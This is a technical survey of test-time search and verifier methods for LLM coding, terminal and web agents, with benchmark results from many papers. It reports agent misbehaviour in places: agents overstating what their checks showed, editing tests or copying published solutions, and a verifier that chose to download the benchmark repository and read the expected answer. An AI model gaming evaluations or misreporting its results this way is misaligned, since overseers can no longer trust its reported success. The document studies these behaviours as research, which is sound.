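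The critic is a value function that predicts the eventual reward from the history and a proposed action. Zainullina and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number at the end of each agent turn.

The training data came from repeated rounds in which Qwen2.5-72B attempted 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories and was then fine-tuned on a selection of its successful runs. This produced a fine-tuned Qwen agent and 80,000 successful and failed runs for training the critic. None of the runs came from GPT-4o. Each training prompt identified the agent version that produced the run. When the critic later scored GPT-4o's actions, the prompt instead contained "gpt-4o", a name absent from the critic's training data.

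The critic could learn to predict either the run's final result or the score it gives the next action. The final result is noisy because an unrelated mistake may follow a good action. The critic's scores vary less but may be wrong. A standard method called TD(λ) blends the two, with λ = 1 using only the final result and λ = 0 using only the next score. The agent did best with λ = 0.7.

Each step the agent still has to take also multiplies the reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a check that adds five steps multiplies the value of a later success by 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so it must raise the chance of success by about 70% to be worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, about 5% is enough. In the experiments, with a higher γ the agent ran longer and solved more issues, partly because it was less likely to skip testing its patch.

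### Results on 50 tasks

Most experiments used 50 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage solved, with standard errors where Zainullina and colleagues report them. Lookahead used K = 4.

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 22.8 ± 1.05 | 22.0 ± 1.54 |
| Lookahead | 32.4 ± 0.89 | 29.2 ± 1.62 |
| Selection, N = 5 | 32.27 ± 0.06 | 34.0 |
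| Selection, N = 10 | 37.6 ± 0.04 | not tested |
| Lookahead and selection, N = 5 | 39.95 ± 0.06 | 40.0 |
| Lookahead and selection, N = 10 | 44.07 ± 0.05 | not tested |

Even the single-run scores include a little search. If a run ended without a submission, for example because the agent ran out of context, the program restarted it, up to ten more times. This raised the Qwen agent's score from 16.2% to 22.8% but did not change GPT-4o's.

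Both search methods helped, and together they nearly doubled each agent's success rate. The Qwen agent had already learned from its own successful runs, so in this case search added to the gain from training. GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Qwen model, which had a much smaller budget, had nearly the same success rate both before and after search was added.

To save money, Zainullina and colleagues ran GPT-4o with selection only once, so they give no standard errors for it. Based on the standard error of its single-run score over ten trials, one trial typically differs from the average by about 5 points. The 18-point gain from both methods is therefore fairly convincing, but the 6-point difference between selection alone and both methods is only three tasks. The standard errors for Qwen with selection are implausibly small for 50 tasks. They probably come from averaging over many overlapping groups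 of the same stored runs, which would hide most of the uncertainty.

Using the critic to choose one of five runs achieved half of the possible gain from a single run's success rate to pass@5, both for GPT-4o (pass@5 of 46%) and for the Qwen agent (41.8%). A critic trained on other models' runs can therefore help choose among a closed model's finished runs. It was less useful in the middle of a run. In GPT-4o's successful runs without lookahead, the critic's scores stopped rising partway through, and lookahead added 7 points for GPT-4o compared with almost 10 for Qwen.

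Lookahead improved as K increased, but stopped improving at K = 8. Zainullina and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which could no longer tell the best candidates apart. Trajectory selection did not plateau within the range of N they tested. The Qwen agent with K = 8 and N = 15 solved 40.8% of all 500 issues, the best result for an open model at the time.

They describe lookahead as cheap because it multiplies only the output tokens, and most of the cost in a long agent run comes from reading the history. This is less true of current models because their hidden reasoning tokens also count as output.

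The scores are now out of date. In July 2026, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed three models that each solve between 75.8% and 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single run, and vendors have since released stronger ones. Search can improve scores on this benchmark much less than it could for GPT-4o, because fewer issues remain unsolved.

### Value hacking

With lookahead, the critic gave higher average scores to runs that went on to fail. Zainullina and colleagues call this value hacking. It is the same overoptimisation that occurs in best-of-N, except that the program selects for the critic's errors at every step of a run rather than only once at the end.

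Suppose four proposed actions each have a true value of 0.3, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four scores will average about 0.40. With eight such actions, it will average about 0.44, although the chosen action's true value is still 0.3. If the critic consistently overrates some kind of edit, lookahead will also lead the agent towards states that contain many such edits.

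Part of the increase may be justified, because a well-guided run can have good prospects and still fail. The problem is more serious when the same critic then chooses among the finished runs, since lookahead has already optimised them against its scores. For the Qwen agent, selection among five runs achieved 50% of the possible gain without lookahead and 40% with it. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 50% to 57%, but that figure comes from a single trial.

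Zainullina and colleagues recommend retraining the critic on the misleading runs that guided search produces. The owner of a black-box agent can do this without access to the agent's weights, but needs many more runs and a way to find out which of them really succeeded.

### Choosing among whole runs in 2026

Trained critics can lose accuracy when the agent changes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested SWE-RM, a reward model trained mainly on runs from Qwen 3 Coder. SWE-RM trailed the paper's own scoring method by 3.8 points on runs from another Qwen model and by 6.0 points on runs from Nemotron 3 Ultra. The larger gap is consistent with SWE-RM transferring less well to an unfamiliar agent, but two agents are too few to establish the cause.

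Kwok and colleagues avoid training the verifier. They ask an existing LLM to score finished runs, but read the probabilities of the possible scores instead of taking the score it writes. A run's reward is

R = Σ p(v) φ(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the model assigns to score v, and φ(v) is the number that score stands for. If a judge gives one run a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, the run gets 4.9. If it gives another run a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, that run gets 4.6. An ordinary judge would usually write 5 for both, which is the kind of tie that Landesberg found in judges' scores.

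Kwok and colleagues score each run on a 20-point scale, with separate scores for whether it meets the specification, gives the right output and is free of errors. They repeat each evaluation eight times and average the results, so comparing one pair of runs takes 24 evaluations. To limit the number of pairs, the program first compares each run with two others, then compares all runs with the few leading ones. With 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, this method reached 66.2% with three leading runs. Comparing every pair reached 67.4% but took nearly three times as many comparisons.

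A finer scoring scale removes ties, but the judge can still prefer the wrong run. In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Of the two runs compared, one checked the new query properly and the other checked it only against an altered copy of the database. Over 100 trials, an ordinary judge on a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. The 20-point method preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If the program broke ties at random, the ordinary judge would choose correctly about 56% of the time.

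On Terminal-Bench, choosing among five runs of GPT-5.5 raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. They averaged 76.1%, selection reached 78.2%, and a perfect choice would have reached 84.4%. Selection achieved a quarter of the possible gain there, and beat using Opus 4.5 every time by only 1.4 points, or seven issues.

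The agent can be a closed model, since the verifier only reads its runs, but the verifier must return token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't return token probabilities. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, this picked the correct run 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the scores GPT-5.5 wrote itself. After 16 evaluations the gap was only 2 points, so a user without token probabilities can get most of the benefit by asking the model to score each pair repeatedly.

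*Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the difficulty of comparing records of long runs. According to Builder Daily's summary, the method turns each run into a short account of its hypotheses, progress and failures. A tournament of votes compares these accounts, and a second procedure uses them to refine later attempts. The summary gives an increase from 70.9% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Writing the accounts and voting on them require only text from the model, so a closed model without token probabilities can do both. However, a verifier that reads only the account can't catch an error that the account leaves out.

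A program may not need to finish every run before choosing among them. *Before the Rollout Ends* scores unfinished coding runs with a rubric that it refines by comparing the runs in a group. With eight runs of Nemotron 3 Ultra and a budget of 20 steps, its method scored 1.4 points higher than the best method that used complete runs, while saving 85% of the tokens. Early scoring works because agents tend to correct small errors but rarely abandon a wrong first diagnosis of a bug.

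### Restoring only the files

Most of what a coding agent changes is text in files, which a program can restore without saving the whole container. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses this to branch from earlier runs. After every step, it records how the repository's files differ from the original. To return to a step, it applies the recorded differences to a fresh copy. If the agent has changed anything outside the repository, for example by installing a package, SWE-Replay repeats the original commands instead.

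The first run starts from scratch. Each later run has a 50% chance of starting from scratch and otherwise branches from an earlier run. To choose the branching point, the program discards runs whose patches broke existing tests, then groups the steps of the remaining runs by which files the agent had already opened. It favours groups with few steps, because these are less explored parts of the repository. Within the chosen group, it favours steps at which the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were difficult decisions. Each step's weight is e raised to the number of paragraphs, so a step with six paragraphs is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with three.

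With ten patches per issue, branching raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified from 58.0% to 60.2% and cut the cost per issue from $1.52 to $1.32. With Gemini 3 Pro, branching solved only one more issue out of 500 but cost 17% less. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Multilingual, where a smaller open model, Devstral Small 2, went from 31% to 38%. The same model barely improved on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

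Ding and Zhang also tried letting an LLM judge choose where to branch. On 50 issues, this solved 54%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 60% for their rule. The results differ by only one to three issues, but the judge more than doubled the total cost. Their rule needs no critic or token probabilities, but it needs visible reasoning to count. With models that hide their reasoning, a program could count only the text or summary that the API returns.

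Zainullina and colleagues agree that restoring only files can be useful, but expect it to fail on tasks where timing matters or the agent depends on an outside system. For example, if an agent has added a record to a remote database, restoring the repository does not remove it, and repeating the commands may add a second copy.

### Predicting what an action will do

A program can also search through future states predicted by a world model, as NeSyFS does. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), an LLM proposes several next steps, such as sub-questions of a mathematics problem, and predicts the state that each would lead to. Tree search runs on these predictions, so it can return to an earlier state without having to undo a real action.

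For code, a model can predict test results instead of running the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write the test report that a patch would produce. Using these predicted reports to choose among eight runs raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier trained verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. This method compares only finished patches, but it shows that predictions can be accurate enough to rank candidates without running them in a container.

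Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, argue that predicting the full output of a tool is difficult and of little use when the agent can run the tool. A search result depends on a changing web, and a terminal's output depends on files and processes that a model may never have seen. Their model predicts only whether a proposed action is critical to the solution, useful exploration or noise. If it predicts noise, it writes new reasoning and a new action, and the program executes the new action instead.

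In tests on six benchmarks of web search, terminal work and programming, this method beat both choosing among three actions at each step and choosing among three whole runs. It led the best alternative by an average of 6.7 points for an agent with 4 billion parameters and 3.2 points for one with 35 billion. The editing model also has 35 billion parameters, so the smaller agents gained partly because a larger model wrote some of their actions. Training the editing model took about 52 billion tokens of agent data and another 120,000 selected examples. All three agents were open models, and replacing an agent's reasoning would be difficult on an API that encrypts it.

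### One machine, one account

A benchmark can give each of ten runs its own container, but an agent on someone's laptop works with the only copy of that person's files, installed programs and logged-in accounts. Ten agents editing the same folder would overwrite one another's changes. To run them separately, the user would have to copy the whole setup ten times, then transfer the chosen run's changes back.

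Separate copies don't prevent repeated purchases or emails either. Koh and colleagues raise this objection to whole-run selection on live websites, but tree search has the same problem if it makes a purchase while exploring a branch. They suggest a classifier that recognises destructive actions and stops the search from executing them.

One-step lookahead avoids both problems, because the rejected actions never run. A program can also check every proposal against a list of forbidden commands before the critic scores it. The critic still has to recognise a harmful action from its text, and Zainullina and colleagues needed 80,000 runs on issues with tests to train theirs. A user without such data would have to rely on an LLM not trained for the task to choose each action.

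## Choosing each terminal command before it runs

In 2026, two groups tested whether an ordinary LLM can replace the trained critic in one-step lookahead. In September, *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested this mainly on a small agent, with either the agent's own model or a frontier model as the verifier. In November, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta et al., 2026) reported independent tests on larger agents guided by stronger models.

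Both groups worked with terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line. At each step, the agent's model proposes N commands, and the verifier chooses one after reading the task, the history and the commands. The verifier doesn't see the reasoning behind the commands, so the method also works on closed models that hide their reasoning.

### Comparing eight commands

A listwise verifier reads all the candidate commands in one call and picks the best. A pointwise verifier scores each command in a separate call, so eight commands take eight calls. These calls can run in parallel, but the scores are comparable only if a 7 in one call means the same as a 7 in another. A pairwise verifier compares two commands at a time, and eight commands form 28 pairs.

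Kang and colleagues compared fewer pairs by using the two-round tournament that Kwok and colleagues had designed for whole runs. They took the top four commands into the second round. Of the 28 possible pairs, the tournament compares the 22 that include at least one of those four, plus up to three others in the first round, for a total of 22 to 25 calls.

In each comparison, the verifier gives both commands a score from 1 to 10 and names a winner. The comparison then gets the weight

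w = max(|score A − score B| / 9, 0.1),

and a command's final score is its weighted share of wins. A command that wins one comparison 9 to 2 and loses another 5 to 6 gets 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.11) ≈ 0.88, although it won only half of its comparisons.

### A small agent with weak and strong verifiers

The main agent in the *Mid-Harness* experiments was TMAX-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained for terminal work by reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues ran it three times on each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, which covers areas such as software engineering, data processing and security. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, which was 50.00% without any selection.

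| Verifier | Method | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first valid command) | – | – | 49.66 |
| TMAX-9B | Listwise | 49.32 | 51.02 |
| TMAX-9B | Pointwise | 52.72 | 52.38 |
| TMAX-9B | Pairwise | 54.42 | 54.76 |
| TMAX-9B, trained as a verifier | Pairwise | 55.44 | 57.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Listwise | 64.63 | 68.03 |

When the agent's own model chose among eight candidate commands using listwise verification, the success rate rose by 1 point. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose, it rose by 18, so the agent was already proposing useful commands that its own model failed to pick out. Running the first valid command of eight was no better than running a single command, so filtering out malformed commands doesn't explain the gain. Perfectly choosing among three unguided runs would have succeeded 69.39% of the time, and one run guided by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded nearly as often.

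Pairwise comparison helped the weak verifier more than extra candidates did, but evidence that an agent can guide itself is limited. The 4.76-point gain from pairwise self-verification has a 95% confidence interval of −0.68 to +10.20, which includes zero. Self-verification also added 2.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter version of the agent and 2.0 for a 27-billion-parameter version, again with intervals that include zero. In seven further tests with other models, benchmarks or agent programs, self-verification never lowered the success rate. The largest of those agents, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, improved from 50.94% to 56.18% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

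### Training the verifier instead of the agent

The owner of a closed agent can't train it but can train an open model to guide it. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare about 117,000 pairs of commands, taken from 732 runs on 244 difficult practice tasks. They then distilled these judgments into a verifier by training a copy of TMAX-9B to reproduce GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations, scores and choices. They did not change the copy that proposed commands.

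The trained verifier raised the success rate from 54.76% to 57.14%, less than a fifth of the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol. On stored commands from new tasks, its top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 58% of the time, up from 39% before training. Agreement was 68% in the first four steps of a run and 54% in steps 17 to 32. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained verifier did no better than the untrained one (26.59% and 27.34%), so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

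GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, categorized the disagreements it had labeled as the trained verifier's clear mistakes. Two thirds concerned what a command would do or whether it could run. In one task, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate command searched for running processes whose command line contained "9090", killed them, and then started the server. Its own command line contained "9090", so it could have killed itself before starting the server. The verifier flagged the search as broad but still scored this command 7 and the safer alternative 5.

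### Token costs and complete runs

With eight candidates, the untrained pairwise verifier wrote about 125,700 tokens per run, compared with 7,000 for pointwise and 600 for listwise verification. Kang and colleagues also tried a pairwise verifier that gives only the letter of the better command. For TMAX-9B, this cut total token use by more than a fifth and slightly raised the success rate, to 56.12% without training and 59.18% with it. For the smaller and larger agents, it lowered the success rate by 1 to 3 points. This version uses the probabilities of the two letters, which many closed models no longer return.

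Using more compute for the verifier didn't reliably help. When the trained verifier generated five responses for each pair instead of one, its result fell from 57.14% to 53.40%.

Per-step selection also combines well with whole-run selection. The next table compares the two methods for TMAX-9B, which also chose among the finished runs. Guided runs used the trained pairwise verifier with N = 8.

| Method | Success (%) |
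|---|---|
| One guided run | 57.14 |
| Best of 3 ordinary runs | 55.10 |
| Best of 5 ordinary runs | 57.14 |
| Best of 7 ordinary runs | 59.18 |
| Best of 3 guided runs | 66.33 |

At the price of a similar hosted model, one guided run cost about 21 cents, a third of the cost of five ordinary runs with the same success rate. Three guided runs cost about 80 cents, less than seven ordinary runs. Guidance also raised success from 55.10% to 60.20% when the agent summarised a first attempt and then started again with the summary.

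Kang and colleagues kept the agent's reasoning settings fixed, so they didn't test whether API users could do as well by spending the same money on more reasoning for a single command.

### When selection improves the agent

Bhandari and colleagues give a condition for per-step selection to help. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success if the agent executes command a in state s and then continues without guidance. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the commands the agent would propose. For N candidates a₁ to a_N, define

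g(s) = E[max Q(s, aᵢ)] − V(s),

e(s) = E[max Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(s, chosen command)].

The first quantity, g, is the gain from a perfect choice at this step. The second, e, is how much of that gain the actual verifier loses by choosing worse commands. If J is a policy's expected reward and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, then

J(guided) − J(unguided) = (average of g(s) − e(s)) / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that the guided agent visits. Selection therefore helps if the verifier's mistakes cost less, on average, than a perfect choice would gain.

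Suppose half of an agent's commands leave it with a 60% chance of success and the other half with a 20% chance, so V is 0.4. With four candidates, the best one has an expected value of 0.575, and g is 0.175. If the verifier picks a good command 80% of the time when the candidates include both kinds, e is 0.07 and the step gains 0.105. If it picks a good one only 40% of the time, e is 0.21 and the step loses 0.035. With eight candidates, g rises only to 0.198, because four usually include a good command already.

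The formula shows that a verifier can choose well on ordinary runs and still do harm if it leads the agent into unfamiliar situations and chooses badly there. The formula can't be used to forecast a result, because nobody knows Q for a real agent.

In reinforcement learning terms, selecting commands performs one step of policy improvement, judging each command by how well the original agent would continue from it. Training, by contrast, can repeat this step by moving the agent to the improved policy and estimating values for that policy.

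### Larger agents on Terminal-Bench

Bhandari and colleagues tested two open models as agents, Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four runs per task. Two stronger open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as verifiers and always used the listwise method. Success rates in the table come from the number of passing runs, and the last column compares the combined output tokens of agent and verifier with those of the agent alone.

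| Agent | Verifier | N | Success (%) | Steps | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 1 | 47.5 | 64.9 | 1.0× |
| | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 53.1 | 40.5 | 5.2× |
| | DeepSeek | 4 | 52.5 | 40.4 | 5.7× |
| | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 58.1 | 34.0 | 8.2× |
| | DeepSeek | 8 | 52.2 | 34.3 | 8.7× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | None | 1 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 1.0× |
| | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 78.1 | 41.0 | 3.6× |
| | DeepSeek | 4 | 77.8 | 41.2 | 3.9× |
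| | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 77.2 | 33.9 | 5.6× |
| | DeepSeek | 8 | 76.1 | 36.8 | 6.3× |

Averaged over the two verifiers, Qwen's success rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and to 55.2% with eight. The gain from four to eight came entirely from runs with Kimi-K3 as the verifier. K2-Horizon's success rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and to 76.7% with eight. K2-Horizon's gains are only suggestive, because the margin of error was 5 to 6 points in the similar-sized test by Kang and colleagues.

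Guided runs were about 40% shorter with four candidates per step and 50% shorter with eight, so using four candidates took less than four times the agent's usual output tokens. These figures exclude input tokens, however, and the verifier has to read the whole history at every step.

The two agents improved for different reasons. K2-Horizon ran out of context or stopped with an error less often, but it submitted wrong solutions about as often as before (20.2% of runs when working alone, 19.5% with four candidates). Qwen's wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of runs to 34.6% with eight candidates.

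### Changes in behaviour

Compared with random choice, the verifiers more often chose commands that edited a file or ran a test, and less often chose commands that only read files. They also tended to choose longer commands that did several things at once.

In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a C program that matched a compiled one. At step 47 it had worked out the algorithm, but six of its eight candidate commands kept analysing the original program. Kimi-K3 picked the one that drafted the new program, and the run succeeded. None of the four unguided runs wrote the required file. In another task, Qwen had just failed to start a compiler, and five of its eight candidates repeated the failed command. Kimi-K3 picked one that checked why it had failed.

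To measure such changes over whole runs, Bhandari and colleagues had an LLM judge look for 28 bad behaviours in 360 runs on 36 tasks. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the judge found each of five of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | K2-Horizon alone | N = 4 | N = 8 | Qwen alone | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action three or more times | 24 | 10 | 8 | 42 | 26 | 24 |
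| Retried without diagnosing the error | 17 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Tested too little | 11 | 13 | 7 | 49 | 30 | 30 |
| Relied on tests that could not fail | 18 | 18 | 23 | 58 | 44 | 41 |
| Claimed more than its checks showed | 28 | 31 | 30 | 69 | 56 | 50 |

Both agents looped and retried blindly less often, but only Qwen clearly improved at testing. K2-Horizon overstated its results about as often as before. A verifier that chooses among commands may do little to reduce this if all the candidates come from an agent that already treats the task as finished.

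The improvements also appeared in failed runs. The judge found an average of 2.7 bad behaviours in K2-Horizon's failed runs with guidance and 3.9 without it. For Qwen, guidance lowered the average from 8.9 to 6.8, and the share of failed runs with blind retries fell from 50% to 26%.

Some of the reduction in looping may come from shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to repeat a command. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two verifiers, so it may share that verifier's preferences.

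A verifier that prefers visible progress can choose the wrong command. In a data-merging task that Qwen always passed on its own, five of its eight candidates wrote a script with the required labels but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 instead chose a candidate that ran its script immediately but used the wrong labels, and the run failed. Kang and colleagues found a similar mistake in a task whose worked example contradicted its written rule. Their verifier rejected a command to investigate the contradiction and chose a rewrite that was based on a guess and broke the rule. Both groups had told their verifiers to choose commands that make progress.

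That instruction could also have encouraged cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. Bhandari and colleagues had an LLM judge check all 2,300 successful runs. It found cheating in 17 of them, or 0.9% of unguided successes and 0.7% of guided ones, so cheating doesn't explain the higher scores. In one guided run on an ambiguous task, though, the verifier itself chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository because the expected answer was probably there. It then chose commands that downloaded the repository and read the solution.

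### Spending more only at doubtful steps

Many steps have an obvious next action, and sampling eight candidates for them wastes money and can even do harm. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a web agent propose several actions at each step and take the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten, then stopped improving. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark with longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, while token use rose 21-fold.

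Having an LLM choose among five candidates worked better than voting on Online-Mind2Web (27.4% compared with 20.2%). But the LLM sometimes overruled a correct choice on which nearly all the candidates agreed. Lee and colleagues' method, CATTS, therefore uses the LLM only when the votes are divided. If p(a) is the share of candidates that propose action a, the program computes either the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

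or the margin between the two most common actions. If nine of ten candidates agree, H is 0.33 and the margin is 0.8. If the votes split 4, 3 and 3, H is 1.09 and the margin is 0.1. The program takes the most common action unless the entropy is above a threshold or, in the other version, the margin is too small.

CATTS improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than methods that use the same amount of compute at every step. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it can run on closed models. However, it still samples several candidates at every step to measure disagreement, so it can only skip calls to the LLM that chooses among them.

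*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the sampling too. A small verifier with 4 billion parameters scores the agent's first proposal, and the program samples alternatives only if the score is below a threshold. The verifier learned from GPT-5.6's ratings of 30,000 actions, together with the outputs those actions had produced. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, it gave these results on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

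| Method | Solved (%) | Steps checked (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47 ± 1.40 | 0 | 1.00× |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.27 ± 1.86 | 100 | 3.35× |
| Untrained 4B model checks every step | 76.40 ± 0.69 | 100 | 2.26× |
| Untrained 4B model checks doubtful steps | 76.93 ± 1.21 | 12.6 | 1.20× |
| Trained 4B model checks doubtful steps | 77.20 ± 0.87 | 3.4 | 1.09× |
| Agent's own model picks one of three complete runs | 75.85 ± 0.87 | – | 3.50× |

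The cost is low because the agent rarely proposes more than one action per step. If each check adds two candidates, checking 3.4% of steps adds only 7% to the number of proposals. The cost figures exclude the small verifier because it runs locally.

The gain of 1.73 points is about the size of the reported variation. Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 issues from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and no separate tuning for each verifier, the trained verifier raised the score from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. These results more strongly suggest that checking every step is wasteful than that checking a few steps brings a large gain.

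A program can also learn when to stop sampling. In *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny controller to do this for majority voting on mathematics problems. With the closed model GPT-4.1-nano, the controller used an average of 17 answers per problem instead of 32 and lost almost no accuracy.

### Guiding research agents with predicted results

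A verifier can judge many terminal commands from their text, but a web search is harder to judge in advance because its value depends on what it finds. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) therefore trains one model to predict the response to a search or page visit, and another to score the agent's history with that predicted response added. The program executes only the action whose predicted outcome scores highest, and adds only the real response to the history.

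Both models have 9 billion parameters and learned from recorded runs by several agents. At each point in a run, the scoring model's target is 0 if the run ended with a wrong answer, and 0.95 raised to the number of remaining steps if it ended with a correct one. For example, the target ten steps before a correct answer is 0.60. The same two models then guided different agents without further training.

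On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, Seer with 32 candidates per step raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 13.6% to 41.7% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 22.3% to 50.5%. With four candidates per step, the two models scored 29.1% and 35.9%. Majority voting over four complete runs gave 21.4% and 35.9%, but required running the searches in all four. On another benchmark, BrowseComp, Seer made about as many real searches and page visits as an unguided agent.

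In tests on GAIA with four candidate actions, scoring the actions by Seer's predicted results outperformed scoring them directly for seven of eight agents and tied for the other. Executing every candidate and scoring the real responses did better than Seer for six of the eight agents, but it requires extra searches.

More candidates didn't always help. In 14 of 40 combinations of agent and benchmark, 32 candidates did worse than some smaller number. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the correct answers and asked it to choose among the same actions. For the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent on GAIA, the scoring model matched GPT-5.5's choice 25% of the time with four candidates and 10% with 32. Choosing randomly among four different actions would also match 25% of the time. Several actions may be equally useful, so agreement can understate the scoring model's quality, but the model doesn't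 reliably identify the best action.

### Borrowed ability

The largest gains in the terminal experiments came from verifiers that were stronger than the agents they guided. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the verifier's own ability to solve the task, which it applies each time it chooses a command.

Best-of-8 on complete runs can make a run at most eight times as probable. Choosing among eight commands at every step can multiply a run's probability by up to eight at each step, or up to 8²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ over 20 steps. Per-step selection with a strong verifier can therefore produce a run that a weak agent would almost never produce alone, provided that each command in the run is likely enough to appear among the eight candidates.

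In the *Mid-Harness* experiments, TMAX-9B proposed all the commands, so the 18-point gain required good commands to be among its proposals, but the knowledge needed to choose between them came mostly from GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, a verifier smaller than the agent can still help if it has learned something useful about the task or notices mistakes that the agent overlooks. Seer's two 9-billion-parameter models, with 32 candidates per step, improved a 397-billion-parameter agent on all five benchmarks, including from 34.5% to 42.5% on 200 BrowseComp questions. The two models had learned from recorded outcomes that the agent couldn't access. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, even the untrained 4-billion-parameter verifier raised MiniMax-M2.7's score by 1.5 points, though this is within the reported variation.

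If the verifier is stronger than the agent and can use the same tools, it's often simpler to let the verifier do the task. Bhandari and colleagues cite public results of about 88% for Kimi-K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, obtained with a different agent program. With Kimi-K3 as the verifier, K2-Horizon reached 78% and Qwen reached 58%. Kimi-K3 wrote 67,000 to 98,000 tokens per run to choose commands, while K2-Horizon used 72,000 to attempt a whole task alone. Unless Kimi-K3 needs far more tokens than K2-Horizon to do a task, running it as the agent would have been cheaper and more successful. The same reasoning applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads the history at every step whether it writes a command or chooses one.

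Keeping the weaker agent makes sense if it has specialised training that the verifier lacks, if the verifier is needed at only a few steps, or if the verifier is a small model that can score actions but not carry out the task.

Owners of black-box agents often already use the strongest model available, so they have no stronger verifier. Their remaining options are self-verification and small trained verifiers. With strong agents on terminal and coding tasks, these methods have added at most about 5 points, and usually less.

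## EvoTest: revising the agent's prompt and settings between attempts

An agent's owner can search for better instructions instead of choosing among the agent's outputs. The improvements stay in the prompt, so each later task needs only one run.

Instructions can also make a rare action common, which selection can't always do. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the text game Zork 1, where a deafening noise stops the player from taking a platinum bar until they type "echo". If an agent tries this once in a thousand attempts, best-of-8 raises the chance to at most 0.8%. A prompt that includes the solution can make the agent almost certain to try it, but the agent or the LLM that writes the prompt has to find the solution first.

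Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) is an early method of this kind. After each attempt, the agent writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next, and the program adds the note to the next prompt. An agent that wasted its moves on a locked pantry might write that it should first look for the key in the living room. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) extends the idea beyond the prompt to the agent's memory, settings and tools.

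### Fifty attempts at one game

He and colleagues tested their method on six text adventure games: Detective, Library, Zork 1, Zork 3, Balances and Temple. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, types a command and sees how its score changes. It plays the same game for 50 episodes of up to 110 steps, and every episode starts from the same state. Their benchmark, J-TTL, measures

(total score over all 50 episodes) / (50 × the highest possible score in one episode).

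The measure rewards fast learning. An agent that scores nothing for 25 episodes and then plays perfectly gets 0.5, while one that learns the solution in five episodes gets about 0.9.

EvoTest uses two models. The actor, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4, plays an episode with a fixed configuration. The evolver, OpenAI's o3, then reads the full transcript and proposes changes to four things:

- **Prompt:** o3 lists the actions that worked, the actions to avoid and the places still to explore.
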